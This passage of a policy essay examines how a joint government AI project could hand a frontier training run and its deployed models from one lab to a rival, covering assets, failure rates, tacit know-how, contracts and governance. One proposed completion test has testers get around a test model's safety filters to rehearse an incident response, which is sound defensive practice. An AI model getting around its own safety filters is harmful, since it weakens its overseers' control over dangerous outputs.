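The case also did not test whether the government could make an unwilling lab help. Anthropic had offered to help before anyone threatened it, and its main task was to leave existing copies of Claude alone. The President's threat of criminal consequences may have made no difference. If it did, its effect would be very hard to separate from that of the company's wish to look reliable to its other customers.

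Threats might work less well on the people a transfer depends on. The President's post called those running Anthropic "Leftwing nut jobs". Insults don't affect a file already on a government computer, but an engineer who is supposed to spend three months teaching a competitor can resign. The successor's staff may not support the government either. Employees of OpenAI and Google, two of the firms that stood to gain from Anthropic's removal, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

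## What would transferring a live training and deployment operation take?

The rival lab in the hypothetical joint project has a harder job than the labs that replaced Claude at the Pentagon. It has to continue training a model that another company left unfinished while keeping other models available to their users.

### What the successor has to receive

To continue the training run, the rival needs seven things:

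- Checkpoints that include the optimiser state, a running record that the training algorithm keeps for each weight and uses to decide how far to move it next.
- The training data and the order in which the run reads them, so that the model doesn't see some text twice and miss other text.
- The training code and its settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step.
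- The cluster configuration, which covers how thousands of processors (GPUs) connect, which software versions they run and how they divide up the model.
- The reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring that a model usually learns from after its initial training on text.
- The evaluations of ability and safety, with the scores of earlier checkpoints for comparison.
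- The log of faults and fixes, which records what went wrong, what people changed and why.

A lab that delivered only the weights could claim to have handed over the model, since the weights are enough to answer users' questions, but they aren't enough to continue the training run properly. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on modelling the performance of large training runs, counts the optimiser state and random number seeds as part of the complete state that a run must save. Without them, the rival could restart from the same weights, but training might be unstable at first, and the rival would struggle to tell whether a strange result was its own mistake.

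The log is probably the item most likely to be in poor shape, because nothing breaks when people neglect it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement-learning training, contains a good example that groups dozens of faults into families, such as answers that grow too long, and directs the reader to a fuller account of each. The list is meant to be useful at 2 a.m., and a successor needs much the same thing.

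To keep the deployed models running, the rival needs six more items:

- The serving software, which loads the weights, divides users' requests among the processors and returns the answers.
- The safety filters, which are rules or smaller models that block dangerous requests and answers.
- The monitoring system, which tracks speed, errors and signs of misuse, and alerts whoever is on duty.
- The incident procedures, which tell staff whom to call, what they may switch off and whom they must notify.
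- The access keys, meaning the passwords and digital credentials for computers, encrypted files and outside services.
- The user data, including accounts, stored conversations and each customer's settings, as far as privacy law allows.

The outgoing staff know the old keys, so the rival should replace each system's keys as soon as it takes charge of that system. From then on, the lab can help with that system only through access that the rival grants and supervises.

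The partnership agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025 has a shorter list. According to OpenAI (2025), Microsoft keeps rights to model architecture, weights, inference code (the serving software), fine-tuning code and data-center technology. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end by 2030, two years before its rights to models and products. The public summary doesn't mention training data, evaluations or logs. A project that copied this list into its own contract would get most of what it needed to serve a trained model, but much less of what it needed to finish training one.

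### How often large runs need people

Large training runs break down often. Meta's early language model OPT-175B trained on 992 GPUs for about two months. According to *OPT* (2022), hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones, and staff removed more than 100 machines from service. *GoCkpt* (2025) reports that the longest stable stretch of what is apparently the same run was 2.8 days.

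The training run also had problems unrelated to hardware. When the model's prediction error rose suddenly, Meta's staff lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. Early in the run, they also reduced the limit on the size of each update from 1.0 to 0.3 because that seemed to help with stability. A successor who received only the latest settings file would see 0.3 without knowing that 1.0 had caused problems. In this case, an outsider can learn that from the logbook Meta published.

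Meta trained its later model, Llama 3, on 16,384 GPUs. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Meta still kept the run productive more than 90% of the time and reported that only three interruptions had needed significant manual work. Its engineers had automated most of the restarting in the two years since OPT.

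Newer runs vary widely in how often they fail. China's TeleChat2 averaged four days between hardware failures, and its longest unbroken session lasted 288 hours, according to the *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025). *PHOENIX* (2026) cites a system of about 100,000 GPUs that failed roughly every 18 minutes and took about 10 minutes to recover each time. Runs of that size commonly save a lasting checkpoint every 100 steps. At 20 seconds a step, that is every 33 minutes, so on average the system would fail before reaching the next checkpoint. Such a run needs special recovery software to make good progress, and a successor would have to receive that software and know how it works.

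Over a 90-day handover, the rival would see about 700 interruptions at Llama 3's rate but only about 22 at TeleChat2's. So it would get plenty of practice with common failures on a very large run, but perhaps not much on a smaller or more reliable one.

Restarting the job fixes some of these failures. *Leto* (2026) reports that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, while a study of 256 GPUs found that restarting the training processes could resolve 73%. The rest need repair, replacement or diagnosis.

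People also stop runs on purpose. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) counted 9,582 manual interruptions in three months, mostly because staff wanted to change the code to improve performance or try new configurations. This figure covers every language-model training job on the company's platform, so it doesn't show how much attention one run needs. But together with Meta's experience, it suggests that automation handles much of the restarting while people still decide what to change. *BootSeer* (2025), a study of how industrial training jobs start, reports that when a new approach to post-training doesn't produce improvements quickly, the team ends the job and tries its next idea. The rival would have to make the same kinds of decisions without knowing which ideas the outgoing lab had already rejected.

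Some faults slow a training run without stopping it. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that when the developers of Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters, expanded from 16 machines to 60, throughput fell from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens (pieces of text) per second. They needed repeated tuning to recover it. Correcting a mismatch between number formats made training 13.7% faster. A rival that had the right checkpoint but an old configuration could lose a fifth of its speed without seeing an error message.

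### What documents leave out

Nuclear weapons design offers some of the best evidence on how far documents can replace experienced people. A chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, written with Graham Spinardi, draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories. One interviewee thought a new designer needed five years "to become useful", even with a background in relevant physics. Another had tried to write a classified textbook on weapons design but couldn't because the subject was "too dynamic". Designers learned mainly by working beside senior colleagues, who also reviewed their judgment.

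These experts had reason to stress how hard they were to replace, since some were resisting a ban on nuclear testing. But the history of the early weapons programs partly supports them. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a fairly detailed diagram and description of the first American bomb. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the original project, partly because they had to repeat the calculations and experiments.

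The British had more help, because more than twenty of their scientists had worked at Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the bomb, and some of them compiled a working manual from memory. Britain's program still took five years. The scientists could list the bomb's components, but they had only a sketchy knowledge of how to work with plutonium metal because they hadn't taken part in everything the laboratory did. A rival that hired ten of the outgoing lab's engineers might find a similar gap if none of them had looked after the training data.

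Much of the delay in both countries came from building factories, producing nuclear material and finding skilled staff, so the delay overstates how long it takes to transfer know-how alone. The rival lab would take over working computers and could question the people who ran them. MacKenzie concedes that know-how can come from related fields, and the rival would already have done very similar work in training its own frontier models.

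Fogbank, a classified material used in some American nuclear warheads, shows what can happen when the experienced people have already gone. The government made it in the 1980s and later dismantled most of the production plant. When the National Nuclear Security Administration needed more in 2000, it had few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had left. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) found that trouble with Fogbank delayed the first refurbished warhead by a year and led to a $69 million overrun. The agency had decided against an alternative material in 2000 because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. Its own review of an earlier warhead program had warned against assuming "we did it before so we can do it again".

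The agency denied that it had forgotten the recipe, but admitted that the departures had made the work harder. In its reply, which appears in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it said the new material was at least as good as the old. But according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, a Los Alamos journal article from the same year explained that the agency had lost nearly all its institutional knowledge of Fogbank.

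Lost know-how explains only part of the overrun. GAO also blamed the late opening of the new plant and the agency's failure to make full use of a surviving pilot plant, where staff could have relearned the process on a small scale. For an AI project, the equivalent of the pilot plant would be a small training run that the rival could practise on while the outgoing lab's staff are still there.

A handover could depend on a very small group of people. In a conversation that OpenAI published in April 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the staff behind GPT-4.5 how small a team could retrain the earlier GPT-4. Alex Paino, who helped lead the GPT-4.5 work, guessed five to ten people, although GPT-4.5 itself had taken hundreds. He meant OpenAI employees using tools they had improved since GPT-4, so outsiders would presumably need more people. Even so, the transfer might succeed if the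 outgoing lab persuaded the right ten of its 400 people to stay and teach, and might fail if those ten left.

Know-how also goes out of date. In the same conversation, quoted in Lockwood's *GPT-4.5*, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said the company couldn't have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same hardware and software as GPT-4, partly because no single cluster was large enough. An engineer who had trained the project's first model might therefore be of little help in training its third.

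### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI is the nearest commercial example of one company receiving a frontier lab's technology. Semafor's *Microsoft's star AI chief peers into OpenAI's code, highlighting an unusual rivalry* (2024) reported that some Microsoft engineers had come to know OpenAI's algorithms well because they helped build the computers that trained its models. Microsoft's rights at the time covered launched products but not secret research projects.

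Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI didn't guarantee that OpenAI would explain everything. In fall 2024 Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI unit, was annoyed that OpenAI hadn't provided documentation of how it had made its o1 model reason before answering, according to The Information's *Microsoft's AI Guru Wants Independence From OpenAI*. He later indicated that OpenAI sometimes supplied its technology late. OpenAI's chief operating officer replied that transferring it was "incredibly complex", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft won't be left exposed if something "catastrophic" happens to OpenAI*. Both could easily have been right, and an outsider would struggle to tell how much of the delay was deliberate.

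An anonymous source in Windows Central's *Microsoft reportedly lacks the know-how to fully leverage OpenAI's tech* gave a different explanation, claiming that Microsoft's constant requests for explanations frustrated OpenAI and that Microsoft didn't know what questions to ask. The source added that OpenAI could share a product as late as possible, leaving Microsoft time to announce it but hardly any to build on it.

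This account comes from a single source describing a strained negotiation, and Microsoft wasn't trying to take over a training run. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, thought it would be stupid to pay twice for the same kind of model. Suleyman claimed that once Microsoft decided to catch up, its own models took six months to match what had been the state of the art a few months earlier, as Semafor's *Microsoft's AI chief on the greatest game of catchup ever played* reported in June 2026. A capable company may therefore find it easier to train its own model than to learn how to continue training someone else's.

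A rival frontier lab should know better than Microsoft did what to ask. With good records and a few weeks working beside the outgoing engineers, it could probably learn to run routine operations. But 90 days seems too short to learn how the engineers recognise unusual faults, some of which may not occur during the handover.

### When AI agents have done much of the work

AI agents now write much of the frontier labs' code, so a successor may inherit better records than it would have a few years ago. An agent's saved transcript can show what it tried, which tests failed and what instructions it received, whereas an engineer fixing the same fault might have left only a one-line note. The project should therefore add the agents' transcripts, standing instructions and memory files (notes an agent keeps for later tasks) to the inventory.

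There may be too many records for people to read, as with the 100,000 boxes that some Medicare contractors inherited, though the rival's agents could search them quickly. An agent's account of its reasons may also be wrong. The lab's engineers may not understand code they didn't write, in which case keeping the engineers for 90 days would help the project less than expected.

A complete record also doesn't show the successor what to do next. *Interactive Training* (2025) presents software that lets people or AI agents adjust a run while it is in progress. According to the paper, different experts or agents are likely to intervene differently and get different results, so the software logs every intervention for later replay. The successor could use such a log to reproduce how the outgoing lab reached step 500,000, but it would have to decide for itself what to change after that.

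The rival may also need access to the outgoing lab's models if the lab's agents monitor the run, diagnose its failures and maintain the code. The lab's usual ban on using its models to build competing ones could prevent this, so the contract would have to license the agents for the project's work, probably for some months after the lab leaves.

The rival could use its own agents instead. Microsoft recently told employees in some divisions to switch from Anthropic's Claude Code to Microsoft's own coding tool, according to Semafor. Switching tools halfway through a training run is harder than switching them for ordinary coding, and the rival's agents would have only the records to work from in understanding the project's code.

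Dependence on an agent is in one respect easier to handle than dependence on an engineer. If the agent's knowledge of the project is in its weights and memory files, the project can keep a copy on its own computers, provided it has the right to. The lab should have no access to that copy once the rival starts using it, because the rival's questions would reveal much about the rival's methods.

### Ninety days, week by week

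This schedule assumes that the 90 days start when the contract expires, as in the standard clause. It also assumes that the approved transition plan is ready and that the rival's staff already have security clearances and signed confidentiality agreements. If any of these is missing, the rival could lose several weeks before it learns anything.

The rival has to do most of its practice on small models because computer time is limited. If the project's 400 staff cost $1 million each a year, about $800 million of its $1.2 billion annual budget remains, mostly for computing. That is about $2.2 million a day, so the $5 million set aside for practice buys little more than two days on the whole system.

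| Week | Training run | Deployed models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The lab copies the seven items to storage that the project controls, and the rival checks that the files open. | The two labs list every service, customer and key. |
| 2 | The lab's engineers go through the log, starting with unsolved faults. | The rival's staff watch the lab's duty shifts. |
| 3 | The rival builds the training software and runs it on a small model. | The rival sets up the serving software on spare machines. |
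| 4 | The two labs' engineers start working in pairs, with the lab in charge. | The rival tries past attacks on its copy of the safety filters. |
| 5 | The rival resumes a small run with the lab's help. | The rival serves 1% of users. |
| 6 | The rival practises reinforcement learning on a small model. | The rival serves 10% of users. |
| 7 | The rival leads the shifts, and the lab advises. | The rival handles alerts while the lab watches. |
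| 8 | The lab prepares reference results for the tests. | The rival takes the planned-failure test. |
| 9 | The rival resumes the real run unaided and tries to match the reference results. | The rival serves half of users. |
| 10 | The rival takes charge of the run and replaces its keys. | The rival takes the safety-incident test. |
| 11 | The lab answers questions under supervised access. | The rival serves all users and replaces the remaining keys. |
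| 12 | The rival repeats any test it failed. | The rival repeats any test it failed. |
| 13 (six days) | The lab delivers its last log entries and loses its access. | The lab hands over open incidents and loses its access. |

The rehearsal in week 6 lets the rival see how the people who built the reinforcement learning environments use them. Without it, the rival might receive the environments but never see this, because the real model is only half trained and may not reach reinforcement learning until after the lab has left.

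The schedule has only one spare week, so if the data arrived two weeks late, the rival would have to take its tests with less practice or continue past the 90 days.

### Tests of completion

Without a test, the outgoing lab can declare the handover finished as soon as it has held the last training session. Four tests would give the project better evidence that the handover is complete. The project's own staff should run them, because the lab would want the rival to pass quickly and the rival might prefer to fail and blame the lab. The time limits below are illustrative.

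In the first test, the project picks a recent checkpoint and the rival resumes training from it without asking the lab anything. Four hours should be more than enough for a prepared team. *FFTrainer* (2025) explains that a large job must first reconnect its GPUs, which took 1,000 seconds in one system with 2,048 GPUs, and then load hundreds of gigabytes for each GPU. The run should also reach at least 95% of its usual speed. A slowdown like Solar Open's would waste almost $500,000 of computing a day if the run used the whole system.

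The second test checks whether the resumed run produces the right results. The lab trains from the chosen checkpoint for 12 hours and gives the project a sealed record of the prediction error and evaluation scores. It then repeats the same 12 hours to measure how much the results vary, since small differences in the order of calculations can prevent an exact match. The rival trains from the same checkpoint on the same data, and its results must stay within the expected range. The lab's first 12 hours are ordinary training, so the only extra sessions are the lab's repeat and the rival's run. Together they would cost at most about $2.2 million, which fits within the practice budget.

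*Numbat* (2026), which describes machine-learning software built from scratch, shows why the second test is needed. In an early attempt, the results stuck at about a fifth of the target for 43 passes through the data before anyone noticed, because the program hadn't crashed and its prediction error was still falling. The developers later compared each pass with a run of the established software, which helped them find the faults. Four different faults looked the same at first, so the comparison could reveal a problem before anyone knew the cause. Twelve hours of testing could still miss a fault that builds up over weeks, so the rival should keep comparing its evaluation scores with those of earlier checkpoints after it takes charge.

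For the third test, the project disables some of the serving machines without telling the rival the date in advance. The rival has to restore service within the time limit already in the outgoing lab's contract. It should also check that the safety filters and monitoring are running again, because a model can answer users normally without either.

The fourth test simulates a safety incident. The project's testers might get around the filters and obtain dangerous instructions from a test copy of the model. The rival must notice, limit access, preserve the evidence, notify the right officials and correct the filter without blocking ordinary users. An official with the authority to withdraw the model should take part, because it is difficult to decide whether to withdraw it while people depend on it.

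Passing all four tests would show only that a rival can operate what it received. It could still meet a fault later that only an engineer who worked on the operation before the transfer would recognise.

### What a contract can reach

In the table, "compel" means the contract can name something specific and an outsider can check whether the lab provided it. The label assumes the project has secured the legal rights to each asset. A court can't make the lab's employees stay, so anything that depends on a particular person falls into one of the other two groups.

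| Item | What a contract can do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints with optimiser state | Compel | An expert can load them and resume the run. |
| Training data and their order | Compel | The project can check them against the run's records, though data from other companies may need new licences. |
| Training code and settings | Compel | The rival can build and run the software. |
| Cluster configuration | Compel | The project can inspect its own computers. |
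| Reinforcement-learning environments | Compel | The rival can run each task and check its scoring. |
| Evaluations | Compel | The rival can repeat them on an old checkpoint and compare scores. |
| Log of faults and fixes | Compel | The project can require regular entries and check them during the contract. |
| Serving software, safety filters and monitoring | Compel | The rival can install and test them before it takes over. |
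| Incident procedures | Compel | The project can use them in a drill. |
| Access keys | Compel | Each key either works or doesn't. |
| User data | Compel | The project can count the records, but privacy law may limit the transfer. |
| Agents' transcripts, instructions and memory files | Compel | The project can store them as the agents work. |
| Licence to use the lab's models | Compel | The lab can agree to it before it wins the contract. |
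| A set number of training hours | Compel | The project can keep attendance records. |
| Frank log entries and clear teaching | Encourage | A lab can fill in every entry and attend every session without explaining much. |
| Key engineers staying for 90 days | Encourage | A bonus may persuade them, but they can resign. |
| Engineers moving to the rival | Encourage | The lab can release them, but each person decides whether to go. |
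| Judgment about rare faults | Cannot reach | It comes from years of experience, and the fault may not occur during the handover. |
| Know-how that people don't realise they have | Cannot reach | Nobody can list it in a contract or think to ask for it. |
| The rival's ability to learn | Cannot reach | The outgoing lab's contract doesn't bind the rival, and no contract can guarantee that its engineers will understand. |

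## How could a joint project write a duty that holds?

The standard continuity-of-services clause specifies almost none of what a successor needs, although a contract can specify most of it. A joint project could write stronger terms, but they would cost money, and some would make the work less attractive to the lab that has to sign.

### Termination and a longer period

The cheapest improvement is to make the duty apply however the contract ends. A lab would reasonably object to continuing work after the project had stopped paying, so the project could put the money in a separate account at the start. In the invented case, 90 days of running costs, training and fees would cost up to $348 million, which is a lot for governments to leave idle for five years. An account for the training alone would need $30 million.

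The project may also want the right to refuse help. If it ended the contract because the lab had been careless with a dangerous model, it might not want the lab's engineers on the system for another three months. It would then have to manage with whatever it already had.

A longer transition period would help in an ordinary handover. If it ran from six months before expiry to six months after, the successor would have about four times as long to learn. At $30 million a quarter, the training would cost $120 million, or a tenth of a year's budget. But the project would have to choose the successor before the period began, and if that took as long as it did at Jefferson Lab, the search would have to start about a year and a half before the contract expired. The outgoing lab's staff would also have longer to find other jobs.

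### The EU's rules for cloud providers

European law already sets dates for a handover between competing technology companies. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud services the right to move to another provider or to their own computers. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets these limits:

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Customer's notice | At most two months |
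| Move to the new provider | 30 days after the notice period, while the old service continues |
| Move that isn't technically feasible in 30 days | Up to seven months, if the provider explains why within 14 working days of the request |
| Customer's own extension | Once, for as long as the customer thinks appropriate |
| Retrieval of data afterwards | At least 30 days |

An ordinary move therefore takes up to about four months, and a difficult one up to ten unless the customer extends it. A provider that wants more than 30 days must prove it needs them, according to a recital that the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces. A joint project should copy that rule, because a customer usually can't see why its supplier is slow. The Act also requires the new provider to cooperate in good faith, whereas the US clause binds only the outgoing contractor.

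According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the right to leave covers contracts signed before the Act applied. A legislature can therefore add a duty that customers forgot to negotiate.

National regulators enforce these rules, so a customer can complain to one instead of suing. Germany gave the job to its Federal Network Agency in May 2026. A joint project could get some of the same benefit if its contract named an independent expert with the power to decide within a few days whether a delivery is late or incomplete.

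The rules on price are less suitable for a frontier lab. Providers may now charge only the costs directly linked to the move, and from January 12, 2027 they may charge nothing. Nordqvist (2026), in *EU cloud switching fees end in January*, notes that penalties for leaving a fixed-term contract early can still apply. A ban on charges makes sense for an export that a provider repeats for thousands of customers, but a lab that had to teach a rival for free would have one more reason to do it badly.

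The Act probably wouldn't cover the invented project anyway, because the lab works on the project's own computers. This would be less certain if the lab ran the models in its own data centers. In July 2025 it was still unclear whether the rules covered "AI as a Service", according to *the digital decade and its transformative impact on cloud* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

Even where the Act applies, a provider doesn't have to hand over its trade secrets or intellectual property. The project could take its users' questions and the model's answers, but not the lab's private weights or methods. Services built mainly for one customer and not sold generally are also exempt from some of the rules, including the ban on charges, but not from the time limits.

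In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes that would exempt many custom-made services from most of the switching rules, but only under contracts signed by September 12, 2025, so they wouldn't help a lab that signed a new contract. The member governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Parliament wasn't expected to adopt its own before early 2027, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026). The original rules therefore still apply in December 2026.

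It is too early to know how well the EU Data Act's cloud switching rules work. The Dutch regulator was still taking comments on draft guidelines in early November, according to Telecompaper's *ACM publishes draft guidelines on cloud switching rules for EU Data Act*. But drafters can borrow from the European Commission's *Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access and use*, published on October 29, which includes voluntary clauses on switching, termination and keeping a service running during a move.

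### Plans, deliverables and licences

The project could require a transition plan at signing and an update every year, much as the British template does. It could make part of each year's fee depend on an approved update. If the outgoing lab and its successor later disagreed about changes, the last approved plan would apply. Five people working on the plan full-time, at $1 million each, would cost $5 million a year.

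The project's own office needs a similar duty, because poor preparation by American agencies has been the most common cause of bad handovers. The EU's rules for financial firms, known as DORA, put this duty on the customer. A bank must have its own strategy for leaving a technology supplier, including a transition period, according to the trade site A-Team Insight.

Wherever possible, the contract should name specific files and dates rather than rely on "best efforts" alone. For example, the lab could copy a full checkpoint and the training code to the project's storage every week, and the fault log every day. If it did this throughout the contract, it would have little left to withhold at the end. But each extra copy of the weights gives thieves another target. Any list will also go out of date between updates, so the project should keep the promise of best efforts to cover what the list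 omits.

The successor also needs permission to use these files. At signing, the lab could grant a licence to whoever operates the project later, and agree that the licence will continue for several years after the contract ends, even during a dispute. The lab could then sue for money but would find it hard to stop the work. The lab would charge for such a licence, but probably less if the successor could use the material only for the project. An escrow agent could hold any private weights that the lab wouldn't deliver in advance.

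### Rehearsals, a second team and a separate company

Once a year, the project could give an outside team a recent checkpoint and ask it to resume training on a copy. At the rates above, the computing would cost about $2.2 million each time, or $11 million over five years, which is less than 0.2% of what the project pays the lab. If the attempt failed in the second year, the project would learn what was missing while the lab still had three years of fees to earn.

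A permanent second team would learn more than occasional visitors. Forty engineers at $1 million each a year would cost $200 million over five years. By working alongside the lab, they could pick up some of its unwritten know-how. If they came from a rival, though, the lab would be teaching a competitor from the first day. A team employed by the project would be less of a threat to the lab, but governments might struggle to match the labs' pay.

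Simply buying from two companies doesn't achieve this, as the Treasury found when it moved from Sprint to AT&T.

The most thorough option is to put the staff, supplier contracts and licences into a separate company that does only the project's work. The lab would manage the company for a fixed term and then hand control to the next manager, while the staff kept the same employer. Britain's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority used an arrangement like this at Sellafield, a large nuclear site. From 2008 a private consortium held the shares in Sellafield Ltd, which employed the workforce. When the arrangement ended in 2016, the authority took over the shares and the company carried on.

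AI training relies more than nuclear site cleanup on secret methods that the manager also uses to earn money elsewhere. A frontier lab would hesitate to move its best engineers into a company that a rival might later manage. The company would also lack access to some of the lab's other researchers and unreleased tools, and that access may be much of the reason for hiring a frontier lab. Suppliers would need to agree in advance that their contracts continue under a new manager.

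### When cooperation pays

A lab that thinks only about money will cooperate if

$$H + F > U + L$$

where $H$ is the payment that the project holds back until the handover succeeds, $F$ is the future business that the lab would lose by refusing, $U$ is its unpaid costs and $L$ is what it loses by teaching a rival.

Suppose the project holds back a year's fee, $72 million, and reimburses all the lab's costs. If the rival's gain costs the lab 5% of its $20 billion in private revenue for one year, and half of the lost revenue would have been profit, the lab loses $500 million by complying. It would be $428 million better off refusing and forfeiting the fee.

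The table varies these figures, in millions of dollars. The third row assumes that cooperating raises the lab's chance of winning the next five-year contract, worth $360 million in fees, by 50 percentage points.

| Terms | Held back | Future business | Unpaid costs | Loss to rival | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year's fee | 72 | 0 | 0 | 500 | −428 |
| All five years' fees | 360 | 0 | 0 | 500 | −140 |
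| One year's fee and a better chance of the next contract | 72 | 180 | 0 | 500 | −248 |
| One year's fee, with a smaller loss | 72 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 22 |
| One year's fee, with a smaller loss and unpaid training | 72 | 0 | 30 | 50 | −8 |

Even if the project withheld all its fees, which probably no lab would accept, that wouldn't outweigh a $500 million loss. The project can do more by reducing the loss, which might fall to about $50 million if the successor could use what it learned only for the project, if the methods were about to become obsolete, or if the project's own staff took over. With a loss that small, an ordinary contract term, such as refusing to pay for $30 million of training, is enough to change the lab's decision.

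The table also assumes that a lab that stalls always loses the withheld money. If it had a 50% chance of collecting the $72 million anyway, its expected loss from stalling would be only $36 million, too little to outweigh even a $50 million loss from cooperating. This is a good reason to tie the payment to tests of whether the successor can run the system. Damages would also help, since a 50% chance of paying $100 million adds $50 million to the expected cost of refusing.

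None of these figures is a forecast. A real lab might also care about its reputation with private customers, as Anthropic apparently did when the Pentagon removed Claude, and that reputation could be worth far more than the fee.

### Would labs still bid?

A lab can protect itself against strong terms by asking for more money. If it saw a 50% chance of being replaced and losing $500 million, it would want another $250 million over the five years. Its fee would rise from $72 million to $122 million a year, adding about 4% to the project's total bill, which might be worth paying. But the new fee would be just over 10% of costs, and US law generally caps the fee on a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract at 10% of the estimated cost, or 15% for research. A project under US procurement rules might therefore not have much room to raise the fee.

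Some labs might not bid. This would be a serious problem because few companies can do the work, and the project needs at least two, one to start and another to take over.

There is little direct evidence of how frontier labs would react to handover terms. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon wasn't about them. OpenAI gave Microsoft rights to its weights and code, but in a partnership that brought OpenAI billions of dollars. Labs would probably share their technology for enough money, but a government project may have to be a very large customer to offer that much.

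A lab might also sign the contract and keep its best methods out of the project. This would be hard to detect, because the project would receive a good model and not know that the lab could have made a better one. The project spends roughly $800 million a year, mostly on computing. If the lab used older methods that wasted 10% of that, the loss would be $80 million a year, more than the lab's fee. Terms meant to protect the project in its last few months could therefore make it worse throughout.

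The project can reduce all of these risks by asking for less. It could limit the training to operating the lab's methods. The successor could also agree not to let the engineers it sends for training work on its own commercial models for a year. But the successor would dislike losing them for that long, and nobody can check what an engineer remembers afterwards.

### Several governments, one notice

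Under the US clause, one contracting officer sends the notice and approves the plan. In a joint project, several governments would have to agree on who does each.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work in progress from a research organisation, is one of the more detailed proposals. A coalition of countries, including the United States, would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, which here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project would own the resulting models, settling much of the licensing problem in advance. The draft treaty treats the choice of lab as a major decision requiring two-thirds of the votes, but it has no terms for moving the work from one lab to another.

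The joint project's voting rules could make replacing a lab awkward. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founding members 15% between them. Votes would be in proportion to equity, although the exact voting shares would differ because companies could buy equity but couldn't vote. Ending a lab's contract isn't on the list of major decisions, so the United States could arguably do it alone. But it couldn't choose the replacement alone if its vote stayed near 52%. The outgoing lab's 90-day period might therefore start before the project had chosen a successor.

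Forethought also suggests encrypting the weights and dividing them among the founding members, so that unlocking them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. This is a sensible protection against one country seizing the models, but a successor contractor couldn't load a checkpoint until six governments had agreed. The governments would do better to approve the handover procedure when they sign the lab's contract.

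The proposal draws heavily on Intelsat, which several governments set up in 1964 to own a global satellite network. A private American company, COMSAT, managed the network at first. When the members decided to take over management, they put the timetable in the treaty, as reproduced in JAXA's *Article XII*. The treaty took effect in February 1973, and COMSAT's contract was to end six years later. Intelsat's board had to start studying permanent arrangements within a year and report within four, and the assembly of member governments had to choose a structure within five. A new director general had to take office by the end of 1976 and supervise COMSAT for its last two years.

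Management passed from COMSAT to Intelsat in a transition that lasted until 1979, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). This is an encouraging precedent, since a group of governments replaced a private operator on a schedule they had agreed years before. But COMSAT handed over to its own customer, not to a competitor, and it kept a good deal of business. In 1984 it was still providing technical services to Intelsat under contract, according to MarineLink's *Joel Alper Appointed President Of COMSAT World Systems Division* (1984).

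Intelsat's early voting rules also had a way to break deadlocks. Important decisions needed the votes of the United States plus another 12.5%. For some of them, including contracts and budgets, the extra share fell to 8.5% if the members hadn't agreed after 60 days. An AI project would need a much faster procedure, because 60 days is two-thirds of a 90-day handover. The members could let a single director send the notice, and treat the transition plan as approved unless enough of them objected within, say, five days. Each government would have to accept that a handover might begin before it had decided whether to support it.
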